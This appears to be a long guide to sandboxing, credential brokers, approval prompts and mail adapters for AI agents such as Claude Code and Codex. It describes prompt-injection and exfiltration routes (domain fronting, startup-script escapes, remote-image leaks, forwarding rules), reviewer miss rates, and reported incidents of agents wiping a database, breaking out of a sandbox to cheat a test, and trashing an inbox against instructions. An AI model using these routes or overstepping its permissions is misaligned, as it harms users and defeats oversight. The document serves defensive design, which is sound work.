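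The proxy has two notable weaknesses. In the mode that skips permission prompts, it allows connections to any host that is not denied, unless the allowlist is also strict. It also relies on the host name that the command gives. By default it does not decrypt traffic, so a command can name an allowed host and hide a request for a different one inside the encrypted connection, which is known as domain fronting.

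On Wednesday, the assistant searched Ines's home directory, found her database password and wiped the shared tables. In the sandbox, the search would still have succeeded, because commands can read the home directory by default. But the database client would have failed to open its own connection, so the tables would have stayed intact.

When the sandbox blocks a command, Claude Code may propose running it again outside the sandbox. In the ordinary mode, Ines would see a prompt marked "unsandboxed", and the command would reach the tables only if she approved it. If her tests needed a database, she might get tired of the prompts and exempt the test script from the sandbox. The script would then run with her full access, even though the model can edit any script in the working directory.

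### Why file and network limits need each other

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced the sandbox and credited it with reducing permission prompts within the company by 84%. It argues that limits on files fail without limits on the network, and vice versa. Both parts of this argument rest on assumptions about what a hijacked agent can do.

Suppose first that the sandbox restricts files but leaves the network open.

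1. A hijacked agent can run any command inside the sandbox.
2. Some of what those commands can read is worth stealing. This always includes the project's code, and may include the keys that log a developer in to other machines.
3. With an open network, a command can send whatever it reads to any server.
4. So restricting files does not keep secret anything that the agent is able to read.

Now suppose that the sandbox restricts the network but not files.

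1. A hijacked agent can again run any command inside the sandbox.
2. Programs outside the sandbox routinely run files from the user's disk. A terminal, for example, runs a startup script each time it opens.
3. With no limits on files, a command can add instructions to that script.
4. The next time the user opens a terminal, those instructions run outside the sandbox, where the network is open.
5. So the network restriction lasts only until something outside runs a file that the agent has changed.

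The first half supports a weaker conclusion than its slogan. Without network limits, file limits still prevent the agent from deleting Ines's contracts and fail only to keep them secret. Claude Code restricts reading so loosely by default that secrecy depends almost entirely on the network limits.

The second half requires a host, such as a laptop, that will run what the agent has written. A disposable virtual machine that shares no directories with anything else need not provide one, since a changed startup script there affects only the machine that the agent already controls. Anthropic's own cloud service works this way, giving the agent full access to the server it runs on and relying on the machine's isolation in place of file limits.

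Claude Code lets users turn off the file limits while keeping the network limits. Anthropic says this is only for commands that the user trusts not to widen their own access, because a command could change a file that later runs with fewer restrictions.

### What the command sandbox leaves uncovered

The sandbox encloses shell commands, and Claude Code does many other things. Anthropic's documentation places all of the following outside it:

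- **The built-in file and web tools.** These follow separate permission rules. If a user forbids sandboxed commands to read a file, the `Read` tool can still open it, and the list of allowed domains does not restrict the tool that fetches web pages.
- **Local MCP servers.** They run with the user's full access.
- **Hooks and helper programs.** Hooks are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points, and they too have full access, as do the processes that plugins start.
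- **Exempted and retried commands.** A command that the user has excluded runs with no limits on files or network. So does one that Claude Code retries outside the sandbox, and an existing rule that approves the command also approves the retry.
- **Control of the screen.** When the model operates applications by mouse and keyboard, it uses the real desktop.
- **Commands that the user types.** These usually run outside as well.

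The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, a guide for its staff and students, says the most common mistake is assuming the built-in sandbox restricts everything.

The sandbox does not cover local MCP servers, and this gap matters most for adapters. If Ines's developer packages the mail adapter as a local MCP server, the sandbox restricts shell commands such as `ls` but not the adapter or its PDF library. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* recommends isolating the whole Claude Code process for unattended work, which also confines the file tools, MCP servers and hooks. The user can do this with a container, a virtual machine or the sandbox runtime. The runtime is a separate package that applies the same Seatbelt or bubblewrap restrictions to any program.

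If the agent and all its tools share one sandbox, a shell command may be able to read the mail adapter's login or change its code, unless further rules separate the shell from the adapter. One remedy is to keep the login out of the sandbox, and another is to give each tool its own sandbox.

### Credential brokers

A credential broker is a service outside the sandbox that adds passwords or access tokens to approved requests, so the agent never holds them. Copying a token from a secure vault into the sandbox when work begins still exposes it. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that code the agent writes can read any secret placed in its environment.

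Anthropic's cloud version of Claude Code uses a broker for git, the program that developers use to record changes to code and send them to a shared repository. Suppose the agent has fixed one of Ines's tests and wants to push the change to GitHub, where her company keeps its code. As Anthropic describes it, the push goes through these stages:

1. The git program in the sandbox contacts the proxy and presents a limited credential made for this purpose.
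2. The proxy verifies the credential.
3. It inspects the request and checks that the push is going to the right repository and to the configured branch, which is a separate line of changes.
4. It attaches the real GitHub token and forwards the request.

A hijacked agent cannot steal the token, because the token never enters the sandbox. It also cannot use the proxy to push to an attacker's repository, or to overwrite the company's main branch if the proxy is configured for a different branch. The git proxy is in effect an adapter for a single operation that restricts the repository and branch. The code being pushed is free-form, like the body of an email, so somebody still has to review it.

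On a user's own computer, Claude Code offers a more general broker called masking. A sandboxed command that looks up the GitHub token gets a placeholder, which it includes in its request. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token if the destination is on a list for that token. Anthropic notes that without such a list, the proxy makes the substitution for every allowed domain.

The proxy has to decrypt a request to substitute the real secret, and decryption requires an experimental setting. Some requests, such as those to Amazon's cloud, also carry a signature computed from the secret and the message, so the proxy has to sign them again with the real key. It cannot re-sign every kind of request.

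Anthropic also describes a way to avoid decryption. The agent calls a tool whose server runs outside the sandbox, and that server makes the authenticated request. An adapter suits this arrangement well because its login for the mail server then stays outside the sandbox.

Brokers stop an attacker from stealing a credential and using it from anywhere for as long as it remains valid, but they do not by themselves prevent misuse. Masking checks only where a request is going, so a hijacked agent could ask GitHub to delete a repository, and the proxy would add the token that authorizes the request. Hardy's compiler had the same problem because it applied its own authority to whatever name a user supplied. The git proxy protects better against misuse because it checks what the request would do.

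The sandbox usually has to contain some credential, if only to identify it to the broker. In OpenAI's design, the agent's code can read one such key, but that key can only connect an environment to OpenAI's service. The application's main key stays outside the sandbox.

### One sandbox for the agent or one for each tool

A single sandbox around the whole agent has to permit everything any of its tools needs. Ines's mail adapter needs to reach the mail server, and her file adapter needs to read contracts. In a shared sandbox, the faulty PDF library can therefore read a contract and email it. If each adapter has its own sandbox, the mail adapter has no access to the contracts folder and the file adapter has no network. A flaw in either adapter then exposes less, although the model can still pass text between them.

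Separate sandboxes with fixed rules are still too coarse for some tasks. Pushing code to GitHub is usually what the developer wants, but not when the project contains a secret key. Adam and colleagues at Brown University therefore propose sandboxes whose rules change with each call. They place these sandboxes inside the tool's code, around individual effects such as writing a file or opening a connection.

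The scheme relies on tool developers to install these sandboxes, and a developer may forget one. A program therefore analyses the tool's code in advance and produces a synopsis, a short list of the effects the tool could have. For the file-writing tool with hidden metrics, the synopsis includes a network write, regardless of the tool's description. The program also checks that the effects go through sandboxes and that no code tampers with the sandboxes' settings.

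When the model requests a call, a policy engine on the user's side compares the synopsis with the user's policy. It rejects the call if the tool has a forbidden effect and is not sandboxed. Otherwise it forwards the call with rules that apply only to that call, such as permission to write only in the workspace. A full system would also need remote attestation, a hardware-backed proof that the server is running the code that the program analysed.

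Adam and colleagues built a prototype for tools written in the language Rust and tried it on three scenarios. Each scenario had an intended version and a harmful one:

- A developer asks the agent to save a key in a project file and add a line to the shell's startup script. In the harmful version, the model saves the key in the wrong directory.
- A developer edits code with a shared set of tools. In the harmful version, the code is proprietary and a tool secretly reports its use to an outside server.
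- A developer copies a settings file into a project and then publishes the project on GitHub. In the harmful version, the file contains a secret key.

They recorded sessions with two small Claude models and replayed them under four kinds of protection. The global sandbox was Anthropic's runtime, which applied one fixed policy to the entire tool server.

| Protection | Intended versions allowed | Harmful versions blocked |
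| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One global sandbox | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Code analysis with a sandbox for each effect | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The global sandbox blocked the change to the startup script that the developer had asked for. It also let the metrics and the secret key out, because its fixed policy permitted network access. A stricter policy would have stopped both leaks, but also the legitimate push to GitHub. Code analysis alone could not determine where a tool would write, so it rejected every write in the first scenario. In the third scenario, the combined system could either cut off the network for the push or hide the file with the key and let the push publish the rest of the project.

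The designers chose the six cases themselves, so the cases can illustrate the idea but are weak evidence of how often it would work. The prototype also relied on an oracle, a stand-in that supplied the right policy for each request. In practice, a person would have to write those policies or a model would have to infer them, and an error in a policy could remove the advantage over a fixed sandbox.

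Adam and colleagues expect the analysis to reject more legitimate calls in Python and JavaScript, which many tools use, because code in those languages is harder to analyse. The analysis also cannot follow what happens inside a shell command, a database or a web service. Most of the prototype's sandboxes are thin layers of code in the tool's own process, so an attacker who took over that process through a faulty parser could probably bypass them. They would work best inside an operating-system sandbox, which would still restrict the process after such an attack.

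### Allowed destinations and mounted directories

An egress allowlist, which names the permitted destinations for traffic leaving the sandbox, controls where a connection goes but not what the destination does next. If an allowed website will fetch any address on request, the sandbox can reach the whole internet through it. If the website accepts uploads from anyone, data from the sandbox can be left there for an attacker to collect. GitHub is commonly on such lists, and anyone, including an attacker, can open an account there. Anthropic advises developers to ensure that the agent's credentials for an allowed domain cannot trigger further requests or carry data out.

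An assistant with more access than its task requires can also harm people who have nothing to do with the task. The Hacker News' *Claude Cowork Flaw Could Let AI Agent Escape Its VM* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a sandbox during a security test and breached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on the test.

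Developers can shorten the allowlist or replace a broad entry with something narrower. A proxy that decrypts traffic can permit downloads from one repository and refuse uploads, much as the git proxy permits pushes to one branch. Alternatively, an adapter outside the sandbox can make the request, so the sandbox needs no route to the site.

A container or virtual machine also doesn't protect host files that are mounted inside it. Someone usually mounts a project directory from the host so that the agent can work on it, and if the mount is writable, the agent can change or delete the files. Even a read-only copy of a project can contain passwords in its settings files, so Anthropic suggests copying in only the source files that the task needs. It also suggests using an overlay, which keeps the agent's changes in a separate layer until someone inspects them. Sockets need the same care, because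 a sandbox that can reach the socket controlling Docker effectively has access to the whole host.

In July 2026, the security company Accomplish AI reported that an agent in Claude Cowork's local virtual machine could read and write files across a user's Mac, because the virtual machine had the Mac's entire disk mounted. Anthropic closed the report without issuing a fix, according to The Hacker News. The latest version of Cowork runs in the cloud by default, so the problem now affects only users who choose to run it locally.

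In the cloud version, the virtual machine no longer has the user's disk attached, according to the statement that Willison reproduces. When it needs a file, it has to request it through the desktop application, which handles the access as a tool call and can therefore act as an adapter for the disk.

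## Choosing what to withhold, what to ask about and what to allow

Somebody still has to decide whether an adapter withholds each operation that a service supports, allows it with approval, or allows it freely. The adapter contains no code for a withheld operation, so no tool call can reach it. If an operation needs approval, the adapter holds each call until a person, or something standing in for a person, agrees. A freely allowed operation needs no approval but must stay within the policy's limits on arguments and frequency.

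An absent operation is safer than a forbidden one, because rules can have gaps. Jin and colleagues publish the order in which AGENTAO checks its rules. Absolute prohibitions come first, followed by read-only mode, the prohibitions for the current task, the host application's rules and the rules of the current mode. If no rule matches, the call goes ahead unless the tool's developer marked the tool as needing confirmation. If the developer forgot to mark it, the call runs without confirmation. An adapter with no code for permanently deleting mail avoids this risk for that operation.

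### Four questions for sorting operations

Four questions settle most cases:

1. Can the user undo the operation?
2. Does it reach other people or systems?
3. Does it expose secrets?
4. Does it widen the agent's own permissions?

An operation can be allowed without asking if the user can undo it and the answers to the other three questions are no. An operation that widens the agent's permissions should be withheld, because an agent that can rewrite its own policy can change every other decision. Codex, OpenAI's developer agent, has a safeguard against this. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, it can write in its workspace by default, but the folders there that hold its own configuration stay read-only.

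Everything else either requires the user's approval or is withheld, depending on whether the user's tasks need it and whether she could judge a request from a short prompt. Ines can tell whether she wants to send a particular email to a particular client, but she would find it harder to judge a request to read an old settings file whose contents she has forgotten.

| Operation | Can Ines undo it? | Reaches others? | Exposes secrets? | Widens permissions? | Outcome |
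| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Move a message to a private folder | Yes | No | No | No | Free, up to 20 an hour |
| Send an email to a client | No | Yes | Possibly | No | On approval |
| Cancel a meeting with nine guests | Partly | Yes | No | No | On approval |
| Read a file of passwords | No | Not by itself | Yes | In effect, since passwords open other services | Absent |
| Run the project's tests on a copy, with no network | Yes | No | Not if the copy holds no keys | No | Free |
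| Edit the adapter's policy file | Yes | No | No | Yes | Absent |

The operation on the policy file is the most dangerous in the table even though three of its four answers are harmless, so simply adding up the answers would understate its risk.

The outcome also depends on the operation's arguments. Ines could invite her nine guests again, but she could not take back the cancellation they had already received. Deleting a reminder that only she can see affects nobody else, so the adapter could allow the same calendar operation without asking when an event has no guests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) similarly notes that pushing code can be routine or a leak, depending on whether the receiving repository is public.

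Some tools come with labels, such as "destructive" or "read-only", that can help with this choice. Codex always asks before it calls an outside tool labelled destructive, even if the tool is also labelled read-only. But the tool's author supplies the labels, so this rule doesn't cover a destructive tool that the author hasn't labelled as one.

### Operations that are harmful together

Suppose the assistant may freely read unread mail, read contracts and open web pages, because none of these actions changes Ines's data. Someone could send a hostile message that gets the assistant to open a page on the sender's website with a price from a contract in the page's address. Opening the page would reveal the price to the sender, even though each call looks harmless on its own.

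In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) explains that this theft is possible when an agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. In his example, an email contains instructions for the assistant to forward the user's password-reset messages to a stranger and then delete them. He advises users to avoid combining all three. He is not reassured by products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying.

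Ines's mailbox has all three properties by itself. It holds private messages, strangers can write to it, and it can send mail. An email assistant needs to read her private messages, and she needs to receive mail from suppliers, so the practical choice is to withhold sending and let the assistant save drafts. Her other tools also need limits on sending data out, because a calendar invitation can carry text to an outside guest and a shell with network access can contact any server. The mail adapter's developer cannot check this alone, since the trifecta depends on every tool the agent has. Willison criticises MCP for encouraging users to mix tools from different sources, because no single vendor can then prevent the combination.

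One objection is that the trifecta covers only theft. No attacker was involved when Ines's assistant cancelled the wrong meeting or wiped the database, and a hostile email could get an agent to delete files even if the agent had no way to send data out. Another is that the trifecta describes nearly every useful assistant, so avoiding it means giving up much of what makes assistants useful. In June 2025, Willison wrote that there was "a very good chance" of a model obeying an instruction hidden in a web page. The best models now resist most such attempts, so theft is less likely but still possible.

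Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) takes the trifecta as its inspiration and turns it into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it changes state or communicates externally.

The last property is broader than Willison's because it covers changes of state, such as deleting a file, as well as communication. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta requires supervision, such as human approval. An agent may also change configuration partway through a session. For example, it could browse the web without access to private data, then gain access to internal systems while permanently losing the ability to communicate.

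Meta suggests that an email assistant either read only messages from trusted senders, or send new mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Ines could use the first restriction for internal mail, but a colleague might forward the supplier's message, and its hidden instruction would then come from a trusted sender. The second restriction suits Monday's summary better, because her assistant can read the hostile message but can't send the contract.

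An agent can cause some harms with only two of Meta's properties. In *New prompt injection papers*, posted days after Meta's article, Willison objected that Meta had marked the combination of untrustworthy inputs and the ability to change state as safe. For example, an agent with no private data might read public bug reports and publish updates to a package that thousands of programmers install. A hostile report could lead it to publish harmful code. Meta could classify the package as a sensitive system, which would give this agent all three properties. But if every system worth damaging counts as sensitive, any agent that can change something important automatically has two, and the rule becomes much stricter than Meta's examples suggest.

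An agent with sensitive access and the power to change things can also do serious damage without reading any hostile text. Meta's examples include a coding agent that filters out untrustworthy material and can then change production systems with little human intervention. Ines's assistant was in a similar position when it wiped the shared tables. Meta says that the rule does not sufficiently protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and that it supplements least privilege. The rule helps rule out some designs, but designers still have to ask the four questions about any design that satisfies it.

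### What an approval must do

Before the assistant cancelled the wrong meeting on Tuesday, an adapter could have shown Ines this:

> Cancel "Contract review" on Tuesday at 14:00, with Daniel Osei and eight others? All nine will receive a cancellation.

She had asked to cancel lunch, so she would probably have noticed that the prompt named a different event. She could not have told this from a prompt that read `delete_event(id="evt_4c1e")`. The adapter should write the prompt text itself, using the event it has looked up, because a hijacked model could write that the event being cancelled is lunch.

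As in LeanGuard, the approval should cover only the call that Ines saw, with exactly those arguments. OpenAI (2026), describing its internal use of Codex, says that a user can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session. The second option is looser and means fewer prompts, but if Ines approved a type of action that included sending email, her approval of one message would also cover a later message to someone else.

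An approval should also expire. If Ines approves a quotation at nine o'clock and the assistant hasn't sent it by noon, she may have since given the client a different price by phone. The adapter can check whether the mailbox has changed, but it has no record of the call. An expiry time of a few minutes limits this risk.

None of this works if the model decides when to ask. A system prompt that tells it to check with the user before sending mail relies on the same model that a hostile message may have hijacked. In AGENTAO, the software around the model requests confirmation after the model proposes a call and before anything runs. Ines's answer must also arrive through a channel that the model cannot write to, so that no email can forge a "yes". A missing answer should count as a refusal. Codex, for example, does not run an action if its automatic reviewer fails or takes too long.

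### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading prompts after seeing many of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, and the company's August 2026 article reports 97%. These rates alone don't prove inattention, because a perfectly careful user would approve 97 of 100 prompts if 97 of them concerned safe commands.

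The August article describes an experiment that provides better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

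The testers worked in an artificial environment, with no projects of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than Ines would be. Anthropic also published the result while promoting an alternative to manual approval. But even the early figure is low. Many people apparently approve dangerous commands before they have had time to tire, which suggests that fatigue explains only part of the problem.

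Users also turn the prompts off. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to allow some shell commands automatically. The rule allowed any shell command for 5% of users. For another 43%, it allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off altogether.

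People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the whole plans they are asked to approve, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some plan rejections probably concern the quality of the work rather than its safety, but they suggest that users read the plans.

A sandbox reduces the number of prompts by letting more operations run without approval. Anthropic measured an 84% cut in internal use. At that rate, a developer would take about six times as long to reach the fiftieth prompt. The figure does not show whether developers judged the remaining prompts any better.

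### Models as reviewers

Both companies now offer the option of having another model decide most approvals instead of the user. Codex's version is called auto-review. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that actions inside the sandbox run without review. When Codex tries to act outside it, a separate agent considers the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely effect. If the reviewer refuses, it gives Codex a reason, and Codex can look for a safer approach.

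Figures for 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use illustrate the effect. The sandbox contained 9,280 of the actions. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user under manual approval. The reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. In four of those cases Codex found another way to continue, so only three actions ended with a question to the user.

Claude Code's version, auto mode, became the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans in August 2026. It allows most file reading and editing within the project without review. For other actions, a model first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks, a slower stage reasons about the action before deciding. On 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic employees, the quick stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But on 52 real cases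 in which an agent had exceeded its instructions, adding the slower stage raised the share of actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

The reviewers in Claude Code and Codex see different evidence. Claude Code's reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. Hostile text in an email therefore does not reach the reviewer directly, and the agent cannot argue for its own action. However, the reviewer also cannot tell whether an identifier in a call came from a real search result or the agent made it up. Codex's reviewer does see tool results and the agent's visible messages, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, so it has more evidence, some of which may come from an attacker.

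The companies have published these error rates:

| Reviewer | Test | Share of dangerous cases it missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Codex auto-review | Invented cases of exceeding instructions | 9.7% |
| Codex auto-review | Invented injections aimed at running code, stealing secrets or uploading data | 0.7% |
| Codex auto-review | Hard version of MonitoringBench, scored by whole runs | 3.9% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 52 real cases of exceeding instructions | 17% |
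| Claude Code auto mode | 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Claude Code auto mode | The commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% |

The tests differ too much to rank the two products. The Codex injection figure also leaves out deletion and data tampering, and with those included the reviewer missed 9.8%. Trębacz and colleagues say most of these misses were not serious. The 17% comes from the most realistic test, but that test had only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

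Anthropic found that, in most of the cases its reviewer missed, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. A request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), for example, does not authorise the agent to overwrite the repository's history. Refusing something the user did want usually leads only to a retry. Claude Code returns to manual prompts after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

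In the experiment with the testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers refused only six that it had allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943. But the testers were working through a stream of prompts, and Anthropic says auto mode may be a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully. Anthropic still recommends human review for important changes to production systems.

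Tests of complete agents don't isolate the reviewer's effect as well. In an evaluation commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs made 720 injection attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But even with permission checks switched off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%, so nearly all the resistance came from the models themselves. For GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, auto-review mode lowered the attack success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%, a larger effect, though some of it may come from the sandbox.

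In July 2026, researchers at the AI Now Institute reported that such judgements can be misled, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*. Trębacz and colleagues do not expect systems of this kind to provide deterministic guarantees. A model reviewer can reasonably take over many of the approvals in the middle category, which tired people handle badly. But having a model reviewer is a poor reason to move an operation out of the absent category, because neither a misled reviewer nor a careless user can approve something the adapter cannot do.

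### Permissions that last for one task

Ines needs her assistant to send mail on some days and not on others. A temporary grant allows the assistant only the operations its current task needs and ends when the task does. But somebody has to write a new policy for every request.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to turn the user's request into a policy, a set of rules about which tools the agent may call and with which arguments. The model writes the first policy after seeing only the request and the list of tools, so no hostile email can influence it. Ordinary code then checks every call and blocks any that no rule allows.

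Many tasks can't be fully specified in advance. In the example that Shi and colleagues use, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The policy then changes as follows:

1. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model proposes rules for reading mail, looking up Slack details and posting messages.
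3. The agent learns that the user's Slack name is `alice`. The model proposes to restrict posting to that name.
4. One of the recent messages contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If this deceives the model, it proposes a rule that allows sending email.

Progent compares each proposed policy with the current one. Write A(P) for the set of all tool calls that a policy P allows. A new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

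`A(P′) ⊆ A(P)`

which means that it allows nothing the old policy did not. Progent checks this with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. The solver looks for a call that P′ allows and P forbids. In step 3 there is no such call, so the change happens at once. In steps 2 and 4 there is one, so the change needs approval. Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee monotonic confinement: without approval, the set of permitted calls can only stay the same or shrink.

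In tests of Progent, GPT-4o, a much older model than today's best, served as both the agent and the policy writer. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% of the time with it. On ASB, another collection of agent tests, the two rates were 70.3% and 3.9%. The agents still completed about as many legitimate tasks.

In these runs, Progent approved every expansion automatically, to simulate a careless user. The results are therefore weak evidence about monotonic confinement, which depends on someone being able to refuse. Most of the protection came from starting with a narrow policy, since the first policy, with no updates, lowered the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, the rate was zero. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so this reviewer would get far fewer prompts than one who had to approve every call.

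*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that handwritten policies are prone to error, and that policies updated by a model depend on the model ignoring malicious instructions in tool output. The second objection applies in full when Progent approves expansions automatically. When a person has to approve them, malicious instructions can at most cause a request for more permission.

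Even a change that adds no permissions can help an attacker. After step 2, the agent is allowed to post to anyone on Slack. If a hostile message convinced the model that the user's Slack name was `eve`, a rule that allowed posting only to `eve` would count as a restriction, and Progent would apply it without asking. The summary would then go to the wrong person. It would be safer to look up the name before asking the user for permission to post to it. Shi and colleagues also exclude attacks that stay within what the task needs, and harm that comes only from what the agent tells the user.

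For Ines, Monday's grant would cover reading unread mail, and Wednesday's would cover running the tests inside the project folder but not searching her home directory. Tuesday's grant is harder to get right because, although a request to cancel lunch with Daniel justifies permission to cancel one event, the model that writes the policy could pick the contract review as easily as the assistant did. The grant would then permit the wrong cancellation, so the adapter should still show her the event before it cancels anything.

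## Email and calendar adapters

Strangers can put text into a user's mailbox, and email sent from it goes to other people. Calendar invitations also carry text in both directions, even though a calendar may seem private. For each operation, the adapter's developer therefore has to determine whose text will reach the model and who will see what the model writes. Deletion and changes to settings need separate treatment because they can do lasting damage without sending anything.

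### Defaults for a mailbox

A mail adapter could start from the defaults below, and Ines could grant more for a particular task.

| Operation | Default | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search | Free, with filters for sender, date and folder, and at most 50 results | It changes nothing, but a broad search exposes mail that the task does not need |
| Read | Free for messages that a search returned, as plain text | Most tasks need it; login and password-reset messages stay hidden |
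| Label or move | Free within private folders, up to 20 an hour | Ines can move a message back |
| Draft | Free, as plain text without attachments | Nobody else sees a draft until Ines sends it |
| Send | Absent, or on approval for a task that needs it | Ines cannot take back a message |
| Forward | Absent | It passes on other people's words and files, often with a long history below them |
| Delete | Trash on approval; permanent deletion absent | Archiving clears an inbox just as well |
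| Change settings | Absent | A changed setting keeps working after the task ends |

When the assistant can only save drafts, Ines's mail program serves as the approval prompt. It shows her the recipient and the text in a window the model does not control, and she clicks Send. She may still click it without reading, as people do with other prompts.

Drafts should be plain text because a formatted message can contain a remote image, which the mail program fetches from a web server when someone opens the message. The image's address can hold any text, including a price from a contract. If a hijacked assistant put such an image in a draft, Ines's mail program might send the price to the attacker's server when she opened the draft to check it.

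Remote images in incoming mail cause a smaller leak. Advertisers use them to learn whether and when someone opened a message, and an adapter that fetched them would reveal to the sender each time it read the message. The adapter should extract the text without fetching any remote content.

The adapter can extract the text of incoming attachments in a separate sandbox with no network access, and the model should treat that text as untrusted, like the message itself. By default, the model cannot attach files to outgoing email. If a task needs an attachment, the model can choose a file by an identifier that the adapter issued. The approval prompt should let Ines open the file, since a contract and its earlier draft may have almost the same name.

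An automatic forwarding rule is the most damaging of the settings. With one call, an assistant could create a rule that copies every future message from Ines's bank to an outside address. An hourly limit would count this as a single action. The rule runs on the mail server, so it would keep copying messages after Ines had closed the assistant or even cancelled its login. Another rule could move the bank's warnings to the trash, where she would be unlikely to see them. Ines rarely changes these settings, so changing them herself is little trouble.

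Anyone who can read the password-reset messages in a mailbox can take over other accounts. An attacker can enter Ines's address on the "forgotten password" page of her payroll service, which then emails her a link that anyone can use to choose a new password. If the assistant reads that message and passes the link to the attacker, the attacker can take control of the payroll account. Login codes sent by email carry the same risk.

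The adapter can hide messages from known login addresses and messages whose subjects match common reset wording, but this filter will miss services its author did not think of. The adapter can also replace every link in a message with a label, such as `link_3`, which shows the model that a link exists without revealing its address. Numeric codes would still get through, and masking all digits would make invoices unusable. Ines would be safer if her important accounts sent their reset messages to a separate mailbox that the assistant cannot open.

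### What Google's and Microsoft's permissions cover

The mail provider also limits what the adapter's login can do. It enforces these limits on its servers, so they hold even if someone takes over the adapter through a faulty PDF library. However, the providers' permissions do not match the defaults above.

Google calls its permissions scopes. The table gives the relevant ones from Google's list for Gmail.

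| Scope | What it allows | What the adapter must handle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `gmail.metadata` | Viewing labels and headers, without message bodies | Little, though subjects are still strangers' text |
| `gmail.readonly` | Viewing messages and settings | Hiding reset messages |
| `gmail.compose` | Managing drafts and sending email | Withholding sending |
| `gmail.modify` | Reading, composing and sending, but no deletion that bypasses the trash | Withholding sending; asking before anything goes to the trash |
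| `gmail.settings.basic` | Changing settings and filters | Never requesting this scope |
| `https://mail.google.com/` | All of the above mail operations, plus permanent deletion | Never requesting this scope |

Every Gmail scope that lets an app write drafts also lets it send them. This includes the narrower scope for add-ons, which works only while the user is interacting with the add-on. An adapter that reads mail and saves drafts therefore holds credentials that can send mail, and only the adapter's own code prevents the model from doing so. `move_message` has the same problem because applying labels to messages requires `gmail.modify`, which also permits sending.

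A credential broker can partly separate permission to draft email from permission to send it. Gmail uses different web addresses for saving a draft and sending one, so a broker outside the adapter's sandbox could add the login to requests to save drafts and refuse requests to send them. Code that took over the adapter could then not send email through Gmail, even though the login itself allows sending.

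Microsoft has separate permissions for writing and sending mail. *Mail.ReadWrite.Shared* lets an app create, read, update and delete mail, but not send it. If an assistant has only this permission, it can save drafts, but Microsoft's servers prevent it from sending them. The developer still has to restrict deletion and access to shared mailboxes, because the permission covers every shared mailbox the user can open. If the assistant saves a draft in a team's invoice mailbox, for example, the whole team can see it.

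A permission's name can also be misleading about what it allows. *MailboxSettings.ReadWrite* covers an Outlook user's settings and likewise excludes sending mail. But those settings include inbox rules, which can make the mail server forward messages automatically, so an app with this permission could still cause many emails to be sent out of the mailbox.

How an administrator installs the app also affects whose mail it can send. According to Microsoft's *Send Outlook messages from another user*, an app that signs in as itself, rather than on behalf of a user, can send mail as any user once an administrator has approved `Mail.Send` for it. If Ines's company installed her assistant this way, a hostile message to her could make the assistant send an email as the managing director. The adapter should instead use Ines's delegated permission, which cannot exceed her access.

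### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, described on X how an agent had emptied much of her inbox (posts reproduced in Willison, 2026). The agent, OpenClaw, is open source, runs on the user's own computer and connects to mail, calendars and chat services. Yue had told it to check the inbox and "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to".

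Yue's instruction to wait had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to fill the model's context, so the software began compaction, replacing older text with a shorter summary. Yue says the summary omitted the instruction. The agent then ran shell commands that searched the inbox and moved messages to the trash in bulk.

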